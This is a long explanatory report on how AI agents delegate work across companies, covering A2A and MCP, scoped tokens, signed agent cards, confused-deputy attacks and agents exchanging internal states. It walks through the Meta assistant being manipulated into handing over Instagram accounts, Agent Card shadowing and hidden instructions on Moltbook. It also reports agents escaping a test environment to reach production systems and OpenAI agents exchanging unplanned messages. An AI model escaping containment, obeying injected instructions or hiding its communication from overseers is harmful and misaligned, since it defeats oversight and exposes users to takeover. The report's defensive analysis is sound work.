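| Unspecified | The state is unknown |

A person at the supplier might once have phoned the engineer to ask about the voltage. Here the purchasing agent answers instead, and it can look up the voltage in the building's equipment register, ask a person or guess. The supplier can't tell from the answer whether the agent checked or guessed.

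The sales agent returns the quote as an "artifact", A2A's term for something a task produces. The specification keeps artifacts separate from messages and warns developers not to rely on messages for critical information. A caller that loses its connection can miss some messages, and the agent that received the task decides which messages to keep in the task's history. If the sales agent uses only a progress message to warn that the motor needs a new bracket, the warning may never reach the purchasing agent or appear in any record.

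Once the quote task is complete, it accepts no further messages, so the purchasing agent places the order as a new task. A shared context number can link the two. The purchasing agent can follow the order's progress by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open or giving the supplier an address for notifications. The same notification may arrive twice, so the purchasing agent's software needs to ignore duplicates.

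The purchasing agent can also ask to cancel a task. The supplier's server will try, but the specification doesn't guarantee success, and a finished task can't be cancelled. A2A has no general way to reverse what a task has already done, so the company may have to send back a motor if the agent cancels late.

### What the caller cannot see

A2A is designed for agents that belong to different owners who don't want to reveal how their agents work. The specification calls this "opaque execution", in which agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The purchasing agent sees the card, the task's state, the messages and the result, but not which model the supplier uses, what tools that model called or why it chose a particular price.

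IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents this as protection for private data and proprietary logic. The supplier can keep its cost prices and discount rules from customers, and the building's owner doesn't have to share its maintenance records with the supplier. Either company can also replace its model without rebuilding the connection.

The same arrangement leaves the facilities manager, who is responsible for the purchase, with little to examine. The sales agent may have looked up the delivery date in a stock system, made it up, or asked a wholesaler's agent that the manager has never heard of. The artifact could be identical in each case, whether or not a person at the supplier checked the quote. If the wrong motor arrives, the manager can follow the company's own logs as far as the task number, and after that needs the supplier's help. Ghumare reports that developers already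 complain about this, because a request can cross several systems that keep separate records.

Companies that know each other can reasonably let their agents work together without seeing each other's internal reasoning, because they can rely on contracts, invoices and complaints, as they already do when dealing with human sales staff. This is harder to justify when an agent picks a new supplier from its agent card in a few seconds and the supplier's agent passes the work on again. The manager could insist on a contract that requires the supplier to keep logs and disclose any other agents it uses, but A2A itself doesn't require either.

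### From a login to a narrower token

Permission normally starts with a person. The facilities manager logs in through a browser and agrees that the building agent may use the company's ordering system. A login service then issues a token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each request. The ordering system checks the token and never needs the manager's password. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes authorisation in MCP as built around this kind of browser approval.

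When the building agent hands the purchase to the purchasing agent, it could simply pass on its own token. That would work immediately, but the purchasing agent would gain every right the building agent has, possibly including control of the temperature. It is safer to exchange the token for a narrower one. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, sketches what such a token could contain. Adapted to the fan motor, and leaving out some fields, it looks like this:

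```json
{
  "sub": "manager@building.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "building-agent" }
  },
  "exp": 1796437800,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-agent-key" },
  "a2a": { "taskId": "order-fan-motor-17" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["order"],
    "locations": ["https://parts.example/orders"],
    "datatypes": ["part:FM-220"]
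  }]
}
```

The "sub" line identifies the person the agents are working for. The "act" lines list the chain of agents, starting with the one now using the token. The "exp" line gives the expiry time, here 2:30 on Saturday morning. The "cnf" line ties the token to a secret key that the purchasing agent holds, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. The remaining lines limit the token to one task, one action, one supplier and one part.

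AGNTCY's software does not issue tokens like this. Today it can enforce "standing authority", under which an administrator lists an agent's tools by name and marks each as allowed, denied or needing approval. The software checks the list at every call, so a change can take effect at once. However, the same list applies to every task, so an agent allowed to use an ordering tool can order one motor on Saturday and forty on Sunday, unless the tool has its own limit.

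AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security evaluation to argue for narrower authority. Agents with the legitimate goal of solving a benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation is weaker support than AGNTCY suggests, because agents that exploit a flaw bypass the permission checks. A narrower token would help only where the systems they reached still checked it.

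An MCP request contains the name of a tool, which a security program can compare with its list. An A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so a program at the boundary between the two companies can't tell a request for a quote from an order without interpreting the text. AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the sender declares the operation. The declaration could narrow the sender's rights but not expand them, because otherwise an agent could gain rights by claiming them. AGNTCY's example of the extension is only an illustration, and no such extension is registered.

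Even a perfect token can't enforce a task's purpose. The manager may want "the cheapest repair that lasts until spring", but the supplier's ordering system can't check whether an order meets that requirement.

### Asking for permission partway through

A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs permission it doesn't have. Suppose the motor can arrive on Saturday only by courier, for an extra charge. The sales agent changes the task's state to "authorisation required" and explains why. The purchasing agent can approve the charge if it has the authority, refuse it, negotiate, or put its own task for the building agent into the same state. The request can then pass up the chain of agents until it reaches the manager.

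The question may also never reach the manager. AGNTCY expects it to reach "ultimately someone", but the specification lets the requesting side contact "another human, agent, or service" to settle it. A program with a spending limit could approve the courier without involving the manager, and the company may want it to.

The specification leaves developers to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it. It forbids an agent to treat the "authorisation required" state as permission in itself. It also forbids anyone to assume that a credential obtained for one step covers later messages on the same task, unless a separate rule establishes this. Approval for the courier therefore doesn't automatically cover a more expensive motor.

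AGNTCY's approval feature sends a notification to a registered device and waits a short time for a response. The notification shows which agent is calling, which agent it is calling and which tool is involved. AGNTCY suggests connecting the feature to A2A's paused state, so that the task waits instead of failing. The manager would then see the original job and the specific action the agent is trying to take, which would help them decide much more than the name of a tool would.

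The A2A specification recommends sending any new credential directly to the agent that needs it, because other agents along the chain could otherwise read it. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, the documentation for a gateway that sits between agents, instead describes a check that looks for the token inside the message. The specification permits this if the two sides have agreed to it. The policy was written for version 0.3 of A2A, which predates the current rules.

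### What a signed Agent Card proves

All of this assumes the purchasing agent is dealing with the right supplier. According to the second part of Ghumare's guide, an attacker could copy the supplier's Agent Card and change only the address for orders, which the security company Palo Alto Networks calls "shadowing". A digital signature protects against this. The supplier signs the card's contents with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the card since.

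A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly this text, but not that the key belongs to the supplier the manager has in mind. A fraudster can register a plausible web address, write a card and sign it correctly. The signature can even include a link to the public key, and a purchasing agent that accepts any key it finds there confirms only that the signature matches the key its signer supplied. To check who the supplier is, the agent needs a key or a web address that it already has reason to trust.

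The signature does not guarantee performance either. A signed card may list a skill that the agent performs badly, or offer next-day delivery when the warehouse is empty. Its descriptions may also contain text written to influence the model that reads them, and signing does not remove it. A2A makes signatures optional and recommends, but does not require, that callers verify at least one before trusting a card.

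AGNTCY adds an "Agent Badge", a signed credential that can contain the Agent Card and that links the agent to an identity in its organisation's login system, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra ID. AGNTCY acknowledges that a badge establishes where an agent comes from, but that whether to trust the issuer is a separate decision. When an agent is buying a fan motor, the most useful check may be to have a person add the supplier to an approved list before anything breaks. The signature then lets the purchasing agent confirm that it has reached a company on the list.

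### The confused deputy

An agent can still use its rights for the wrong person even when everyone's identity is correct. Security specialists call a program with broad rights a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks those rights gets the program to use them on that person's behalf. The term dates from the 1980s, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026).

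Hackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, reconstructed the method from a video that pro-Iranian hackers had posted. The attacker connected from an internet address near the target's home town, requested a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. The attacker then asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a one-time code, which the attacker used to reset the password. Some of the stolen accounts had short names with an alleged combined resale value of more than half a million dollars.

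SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High-Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* explains that Meta had given the assistant access to its account-management systems so that it could help people who were locked out. Those systems received requests from an assistant that was entitled to make them. The one-time code proved only that the attacker controlled the new email address, and nothing in the process established that the attacker owned the account.

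Hylak guesses that the model could choose both the account and the email address, and suggests that ordinary software should have determined the account instead. That works when a user has logged in, but someone recovering an account usually can't. A more practical rule would be to send the recovery code only to an email address already on file. Either way, the check belongs in software that the person in the chat can't persuade to bypass it.

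The office building could have the same problem. Suppose a cleaning contractor's agent may report faults but not change temperatures. It asks the building agent to set floor 3 to 20 degrees because the night crew is too warm. The building agent is allowed to change temperatures, and 20 is within the tool's limits, so the controller accepts the command, even though it would have rejected the same command from the contractor's agent.

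One remedy is to send the contractor's identity with the request and allow only what both the contractor and the building agent may do. A token that lists every party in the chain would make this possible. But this rule is too strict for some jobs. A help desk, for example, does things that people can't do themselves, such as resetting a password. In those cases the agent has to use its own wider rights, and the developer needs a separate check for each sensitive action.

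### Proposals for agent identity

Most of the mechanisms needed for safer delegation exist as proposals or drafts. Several are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents for future internet standards and can change or lapse. One of these, *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), proposes a way for agents to identify themselves and get access to other systems. The table shows the status of this work in August 2026.

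| Mechanism | What it is for | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| AGNTCY Identity | Linking an agent to an organisation and controlling its tools by name | Available |
| Task-bound token | Limiting permission to one task | Illustrative example |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Letting software identify itself to a new partner by a web address | Internet-Draft that MCP already recommends |
| Proof of possession (DPoP) | Making a stolen token useless without its key | Published standard; MCP's rules for using it unfinished |
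| Workload identity federation | Letting MCP servers recognise agents that run as cloud programs | MCP proposal |
| AAuth | Giving agents access under their own identity | Internet-Draft, due to expire in February 2027 |

Client ID Metadata Documents identify the purchasing agent by a web address that its owner controls, which removes the need to register it with each supplier's login service. Normally, somebody has to register every agent separately with every supplier and look after a shared secret for each registration. That is manageable for three suppliers but not for three hundred.

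Soria Parra and Delimarsky, who lead development of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), made agent identity one of the five priorities in their August 2026 roadmap. They explain that MCP's callers are increasingly agents that work for an absent user or hand narrower authority to subagents. According to MCP's fuller version of the roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted-in API keys and long-lived tokens. The working group meant to replace these keys and tokens was still being formed.

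Messaging is another priority for the maintainers, who want servers to notify clients of events and want an existing extension for long-running tasks to become part of the main specification. MCP would then have some of the same functions as A2A. An alarm server might also be able to wake the building agent directly, whereas today the agent would have to keep checking for alarms.

### Rules that the protocols leave out

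*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined whether five agent protocols, as of June, could express six features of group decision-making: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail that nobody can secretly alter. No protocol fully supported any of them. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12, MCP for partial audit support and A2A for partial membership support. All five lacked voting, recorded dissent and human escalation.

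One example is a group of five agents deciding whether a software design meets a company's compliance rules. The company might want to keep the security agent's objection on record and send the decision to a vice-president if the group's average confidence falls below 60 per cent. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol can carry a message containing those rules, but it can't make another company's agent understand or follow them.

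For a fan motor, escalation matters much more than voting. A facilities manager might want any purchase based on an uncertain diagnosis to wait for an engineer, and A2A has no standard way to express that condition. Still, the rating of "absent" for human escalation seems too harsh, and "partial" would be fairer. Kang and Diponegoro define a partial score as covering some of what a feature requires. A2A's "authorisation required" state provides a route to a person, and the specification gives human approval before a destructive action as an example, but it has no rule about when an agent must use that route.

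The analysis also predates MCP's July revision. It treats IBM's Agent Communication Protocol as separate, although that protocol had merged into A2A the year before. It covers only what the protocols define. A company can build its own escalation rules on top of A2A, and many probably will, but a supplier's agent won't necessarily recognise them.

### Support, use and assistants that already talk

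Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organisations backed A2A and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) added that it was running in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference, lists working operations for sending messages and for creating, following and cancelling tasks, so the support goes beyond public declarations.

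None of this measures how much work agents delegate. The claims of production use come from organisations that host and promote A2A, and a company can support the protocol without letting its agents deal with another company's. Stein's study of MCP tools at least estimated usage from downloads. A similar count for A2A would need to separate tasks that stay inside one company from those that cross to another, where the hardest problems of identity and permission arise.

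Some consumers already report that their personal assistants contact other people's. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, used one such assistant, Instinct, to manage email and track flights, and found it very useful but worrying for privacy. Hylak collected posts from September 2026 in which people described their Instinct assistants contacting those of relatives and partners. One user had his assistant ask his sister's for her Netflix code. Another had hers plan a surprise with her boyfriend's assistant, then posted the text her boyfriend received from his assistant. These anecdotes don't show how common such contacts are or whether the assistants use the A2A protocol. Hylak uses "A2A" for any communication between agents.

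In October, Instinct added its agent to group chats, including chats with people who have no account. The company says an agent will not share a user's information or act for them without explicit permission, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *Instinct推AI聊天幫手 群組協作免帳號提升便利* (2026).

Hylak doubts that fixed permissions can handle requests between different people's agents. A roommate's agent should be able to ask whether he has recently bought dish soap, which requires access to his order history, but the same access would let it ask for the most embarrassing thing he has ever bought. If he had to approve each question, he would get so many prompts that he would switch them off. He expects developers to rely more on the model's own judgement, including a sense of social rules such as not spoiling a surprise party.

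He is right that a permission for "orders" can't separate those two questions. But an attacker would try to influence a model's judgement, and his own example of Meta's assistant shows how badly that can go. A developer could offer the roommate's agent a narrower tool that answers only whether someone bought a household item this week. That wouldn't cover every reasonable question between friends, but a fixed limit is better for passwords, payments and account changes, even if it occasionally leaves a question unanswered.

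## What agents say to one another and whether people can follow it

Agents built on language models mostly write to one another in ordinary language, because their models learned from it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers can therefore read and interpret what the agents in a simulated society say. Safety work relies on this too. People monitor agents largely by reading their messages and the notes they write while reasoning, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a report on early results from a research programme.

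Agents can also exchange messages that are harder to read. The table starts with the easiest form for a person to follow.

| Form | A request for the fan motor | What a person needs to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language | "Can you deliver one FM-220 by Saturday?" | The language, and sometimes the background |
| Structured data | A part number, a quantity and a date in labelled fields | The meaning of each field |
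| Data coded as sound | The same data as a burst of tones | A free decoding program |
| Internal states | Millions of numbers from inside the sender's model | A translation into text, which may be incomplete |

### Words and labelled fields

Ordinary language is easy to read but can be ambiguous. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which a coding agent tells a writing agent where to insert some text. The instruction doesn't make clear that a certain marker separates paragraphs, so the writing agent puts the text in the wrong place.

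Structured data removes some of this ambiguity. A "quantity" field containing the number 1 leaves little to interpret, as long as both sides agree whether it counts motors or boxes. But structured data leaves out anything that has no field, such as doubt about the diagnosis. A2A messages can carry both text and structured data.

### GibberLink and data coded as sound

In February 2025, the developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated GibberLink at a London hackathon held by ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* (2025) describes a call in which one voice agent tries to book a wedding venue with a hotel's voice agent. They start in spoken English, but after the caller says it is an AI agent, the hotel's agent suggests switching to GibberLink, and the rest of the call sounds like two dial-up modems.

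The agents switched to this signal because their developers had instructed them to do so if they believed the other party was an AI, though neither had been told that it was. They switched with an ordinary tool call that ended the voice call and started ggwave, an existing open-source program that turns data into sound by varying its frequency. The same language models then continued the conversation. Anyone with a clear recording and a copy of ggwave can turn the tones back into data, and in the demonstration each device also showed highlights of the exchange as text on its screen. Starkov pointed out that modems had used similar methods since the 1980s.

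A hotel manager listening to the call would lose track of it when the agents switched from speech to GibberLink, but could decode a recording afterwards. ElevenLabs advertises GibberLink as 80 per cent faster, and one of its staff called it 80 per cent more efficient, but the company doesn't explain how either figure was measured. It also calls the exchange "error-proof", which can only apply to the transmission, since the caller's agent could still ask for the wrong date.

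### Passing on a model's internal state

GibberLink changes how a message travels, but a model still has to write it. Some researchers want to skip the writing as well.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (unrelated to the login tokens that carry permissions). As the model reads, each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, computes lists of numbers for every token and stores two of them. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and the value holds the information it contributes. The stored keys and values form the KV cache, which the model reuses so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a token. Normally, an agent sends only its text, and the next agent has to build a new cache from it. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, covers 18 methods for exchanging internal states directly, many of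 which send the cache.

Cache-to-Cache connects two different models. Fu and colleagues call the model that supplies information the Sharer and the model that answers the Receiver. The exchange has four steps:

1. Both models read the same question and build their own caches.
2. A separate network, the fuser, translates the Sharer's cache into a form the Receiver can use.
3. The fuser adds the translated numbers to the Receiver's cache. A learned switch at each layer determines whether that layer receives any.
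4. The Receiver writes its answer from the combined cache.

Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, on 500,000 examples, and left both models unchanged. For comparison, they also had the Sharer write an analysis of each question for the Receiver to read. They tested both methods on four sets of multiple-choice questions, with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the Receiver. On its own, Qwen3-0.6B answered 37.0 per cent of the questions correctly.

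| Sharer | Accuracy with text | Accuracy with the cache | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times as fast |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42.4% | 46.6% | 1.5 times as fast |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.8% | 48.8% | 14.4 times as fast |

The last speed-up is so large mainly because Qwen3-4B-Base often does not follow instructions and wrote very long messages in the text version. The paper's headline figure of 2.5 times matches the average of the other two pairs. On one test, the Qwen2.5 Sharer took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token analysis, while fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds.

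Even the best pair answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and larger Receivers gained less from the cache. The fuser was also large, with 478 million adjustable numbers compared with the Receiver's 596 million. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) describes a much smaller alternative. In early experiments, a 13-megabyte version was more accurate than a 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache fuser when the two communicating models had the same text. The method also works when the models have read different things, as agents usually have, and there it was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text.

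*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a method that removes text from both the messages between agents and each agent's own reasoning. It builds teams from copies of a single model, which take roles such as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Because the copies share the same internal format, the method needs no extra training.

1. The planner reads the question. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds the last list of numbers it computed back in as its next input, after a small correction that makes the list resemble normal input.
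2. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, at most 80 in the experiments.
3. Software copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
4. The critic does the same and passes its cache to the refiner, which passes its own to the solver.
5. The solver writes the final answer, which is the only text the team produces.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of problems in maths, science, common sense and programming. When the agents worked in sequence, it used 70.8 per cent fewer output tokens than a team exchanging text and ran four times as fast. When specialist agents reported to a summariser, it used 83.7 per cent fewer tokens and ran 4.3 times as fast. The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 14.6 per cent is over a single model. The average gain over teams exchanging text was 2.8 per cent for agents working in sequence and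 4.6 per cent for specialists reporting to a summariser.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, most of the extra accuracy came from using a team, while exchanging internal states mainly made the team faster. A 14-billion-parameter model working alone scored 83.7 per cent in 536 seconds. A team using text scored 93.8 per cent in 3,729 seconds, and a LatentMAS team, which exchanges internal states instead, scored 95.2 per cent in 1,952 seconds.

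Sending the cache from every layer also means moving a lot of data. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes KITE, which sends the cache from only one layer, chosen for its usefulness to the task.

### How much an internal state can carry

One argument for agents exchanging internal states instead of text is that internal states can hold more information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold up to 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much.

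Both figures are upper limits and don't measure meaning. The next word in a sentence is often easy to guess, so a typical token carries far fewer than 17 bits. Much of the capacity of the list of numbers is also unused, because a tiny change to one number usually makes no difference to what the model writes. A huge number of different lists therefore carry the same message.

Zou and colleagues calculated that internal reasoning could in theory be 471 times as efficient as text for their largest model, assuming that models represent meaning in a particular way. They measured a speed-up of about four times.

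### What the receiving model uses

A better score doesn't prove that the receiving model used the sender's ideas. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the receiver the sender's cache from a different question. If the sender's reasoning about the question the receiver is answering matters, the swap should reduce accuracy.

Changing the cache passed between agents made almost no difference on standard maths and science questions. For the Qwen3 models, any effect was smaller than the 2.8-point gain that LatentMAS claims over text. On a set of medical questions, blanking out the cache reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with one from a different question reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points. The receiving agent apparently benefited from having a well-formed cache, whichever question it came from.

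The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary facts. Cheng and colleagues made up lists of paired nonsense words, showed them to the sender, and asked the receiver which word went with which. With a cache from a list that contained the answer, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that didn't, it scored about 24 per cent, roughly what guessing among the four options would give. Internal states can therefore carry specific facts from one model to another, but a higher score on an ordinary test isn't evidence that they did.

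The same test found no transfer of specific facts through the released version of Cache-to-Cache. The test may not suit that method, though. Rossi and colleagues point out that Cache-to-Cache requires both models to have the same context, but here the sender had facts that the receiver lacked.

When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the cache from another list, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the wrong list. A misleading cache can therefore do as much damage as a misleading sentence, but a supervisor can't find the mistake by reading the cache. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts the agents' internal steps into text, which should help developers find faults. But if internal states hold more than text can express, which is the main argument for using them, the text must leave something out.

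Fu and colleagues suggest that exchanging caches could improve privacy, since the models wouldn't need to reveal their text. But it would also hide the exchange from the facilities manager, so I would expect a company to need a much larger saving before using this method for purchases than for, say, searching old maintenance logs.

 

These methods also need access to each model's internals, and the models must either be copies of the same model or have a trained translator between them. The methods therefore suit subagents inside one product much better than a building owner's agent dealing with a supplier's agent. The experiments with Cache-to-Cache and LatentMAS used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

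### How wording changes in a group

Agents that keep to ordinary words can also become hard to follow. Schmidt Sciences describes GlossoGen, a platform for studying this under controlled conditions. In one scenario, a stranger has to treat a sick alien by following a distant doctor's instructions. The alien deteriorates while they talk, which favors short messages, and the pair repeats the task often enough to develop conventions. In another scenario, a spot-the-differences game, agents under pressure developed their own language.

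Schmidt Sciences warns that a person can't take over from an agent partway through a job without understanding the earlier messages. An engineer who arrives in the morning to find the cooling repair half finished would have this problem.

The best-known case comes from Emergence World, a simulated town built by Emergence AI. Its agents have lasting memories, receive live data from the outside world and govern themselves by voting. *Emergence World* (2026), the company's paper, argues that most tests of agents last minutes or hours, while some behaviour develops only over weeks.

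The findings about language come from the second run, whose details SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) summarises. It had 80 agents in eight worlds and lasted 16 days. Seven worlds each used a single model, from the Claude, Gemini, Grok, GPT, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, and the eighth mixed them. The agents made more than 850,000 model calls. They also developed expressions such as these:

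| Expression | What the agents meant by it |
|---|---|
| "Name-first" | Taking personal responsibility for a claim |
| "Clean null" | A confirmed absence of a signal, as opposed to missing data |
| "Cold read" | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
| "Forge-smith" | An agent that builds tools for others |
| "The ledger remembers" | The record of past actions will affect an agent's reputation |

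*Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that, early in the run, human reviewers could not follow about 55 per cent of messages between Gemini agents, 50 per cent between GPT agents, more than 40 per cent between Claude agents, 20 per cent between DeepSeek agents, and below 5 per cent for Qwen and Mistral. Mistral agents were easy to follow even though they used the expression "the ledger remembers", so a group can develop its own expressions without becoming unreadable.

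Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. The environment probably influenced what they talked about, though, because the second run's reputation system gave agents a reason to discuss trust and records.

The percentages need some caution because they come from Emergence's own analysis. As of late September, the company had not released the full transcripts, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis. The share of unreadable messages also depends on who reads them. For example, a new employee might struggle with half the messages between two engineers who have worked together for years.

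### Is it a secret language?

Euronews reported a study's findings in 2026 under the headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says*. Similar stories appeared in 2017, after Facebook researchers trained chatbots to negotiate with each other. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported that the researchers had to adjust their model because the bots were drifting away from human language. SmarterArticles explains that the training rewarded good deals but not grammatical English. News outlets turned the researchers' adjustment into a story about a frightened company shutting down its AI.

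The Emergence World messages weren't secret either. The researchers had the logs, the words were mostly English, and the expressions make sense once someone explains them. For example, one Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", where "cold hands" are independent reviewers. SmarterArticles calls this compression, and the examples support that.

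But a complete log can still be hard to understand. Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, made this point by distinguishing observability from understandability. Suppose the building agent writes "clean null on the temperature sensor" to mean that a check found no fault in the sensor. A manager could easily think the sensor sent no data, and then approve or refuse the new motor for the wrong reason. Ordinary words that agents use in a new sense can be more dangerous than GibberLink's tones, because people who hear the tones know they don't understand them.

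A company could ask another model to translate the log, but the manager would depend on a translation they can't easily check. It would be safer to require the agents to record the facts behind an important decision in fixed fields, such as "sensor tested: yes" and "fault found: no". The agents could still use shorthand among themselves, as long as nobody had to interpret it before approving a purchase.

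### How large groups settle on one choice

Groups of agents can also settle on the same choice without anyone asking them to agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes experiments by De Marzo and colleagues with ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, the agents saw what all the others had chosen and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority, but most models tended to pick the more popular option.

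De Marzo and colleagues found that the same mathematical law described every model, with one number, the "majority force", measuring how strongly the majority attracted each agent. The law also describes how atoms in a magnet align. In the simplest version of the magnet model, the chance of choosing an option is

½ × (1 + tanh(βm)),

where m is that option's lead, as a share of the group, and β is the strength of the pull. If 60 agents out of 100 favour an option, its lead is 0.2. With β at 1.5, the next agent chooses it about 65 per cent of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β at 0.5, the figure is about 55 per cent, and the majority tends to shrink.

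The largest group that could reliably reach agreement was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and roughly 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models generally managed larger groups, so the newer models available in late 2026 may well have higher limits, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

De Marzo warns that agents which behave well individually could settle into a harmful collective state through conformity alone. The experiment shows how that could begin, but its task had no right answer and no consequences, so it couldn't show whether agents would follow a clearly wrong majority. Still, if eight out of eight agents diagnose a faulty fan motor after seeing one another's answers, a manager shouldn't count this as eight independent opinions. Their agreement would be more informative if every agent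 recorded its diagnosis before seeing the rest.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch, opened on 28 January 2026. Some news reports suggested that its agents had asked for an encrypted channel that people couldn't read. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, compares the reaction with the 2017 alarm over negotiating chatbots.

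Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* describes posts that two researchers at the Norwegian institute, Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, collected from the site. Nearly 20 per cent of the posts they analysed concerned cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance, and more than 2 per cent of the content consisted of attempts to manipulate other agents through hidden instructions. Agents on the site had also founded a religion, "Crustafarianism", with a church and rituals.

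People were behind much of this behaviour. The most prolific manipulators included accounts named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan", and according to Riegler, people had instructed them to act that way. Simula gives no figure for the share of posts that people wrote or prompted. That share would be hard to define, because an owner can give an agent a personality and a goal, then leave it to write hundreds of posts. It is therefore hard to tell from Moltbook what agents do when left alone, but the site is good evidence that people will use agents to influence other people's agents.

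### Messages that nobody planned

Supervisors can use a readable message only if they know it exists. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 unplanned messages, and that investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes more unplanned messages on public wikis and other websites, but OpenAI had acknowledged only one of the sites, and volunteers had not traced most of the others to any company.

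## How agents control physical equipment

An agent moves a motor or a valve by making an ordinary tool call, which becomes a message to the device that controls it. The agent usually decides less than it seems to. In the office building with the failing cooling unit, for example, the agent picks a temperature, and a far simpler device works out how far to open each valve.

### From a temperature setting to a moving valve

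Suppose the building agent raises the cooling target on floor 3 from 22 to 24 degrees. The command reaches the valve, and its effect comes back, in five steps:

1. The agent's software sends the floor and the temperature to the building's API.
2. A gateway, which connects the office network to the equipment network, translates the request into the equipment's own format.
3. The controller for floor 3 checks the request and stores 24 as its new target, which engineers call a setpoint.
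4. The controller compares the setpoint with the air temperature and moves the valve that lets in chilled water.
5. A sensor measures the air again. The controller uses the reading to adjust the valve, and the agent can request the same reading through the API.

The controller, valve and sensor form a fast loop, which might repeat every second and involves no AI. A slower loop includes the agent, which may check the temperature every few minutes or only after an alarm.

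A simple controller might open the valve by 20 percentage points for each degree that the air is above the setpoint. If the air is at 25 degrees and the setpoint is 22, the valve is 3 × 20 = 60 per cent open. When the agent changes the setpoint to 24, the controller closes the valve to 1 × 20 = 20 per cent, although the agent sent no instruction about the valve. Most real controllers also take account of how long the gap between the air temperature and the setpoint has lasted, and some consider how quickly it is changing.

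The message "Floor 3 set to 24°C" confirms only that the controller stored the number. If the valve is stuck, the agent receives the same message. The agent has to read the temperature some minutes later to find out whether it changed, and even then a faulty sensor would give it a wrong reading.

### Why the model usually sets the target

Language models often take seconds to answer. In three seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second travels three metres, and a car at motorway speed travels about 90. A controller that repeats its program every ten milliseconds would run it 300 times in that time. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology. This term covers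 the computers, including building management systems, that monitor or move physical equipment.

A conventional controller is also more predictable than a language model, so engineers can test it more thoroughly in advance. And if the internet connection fails, the controller on floor 3 can keep working towards its last setpoint.

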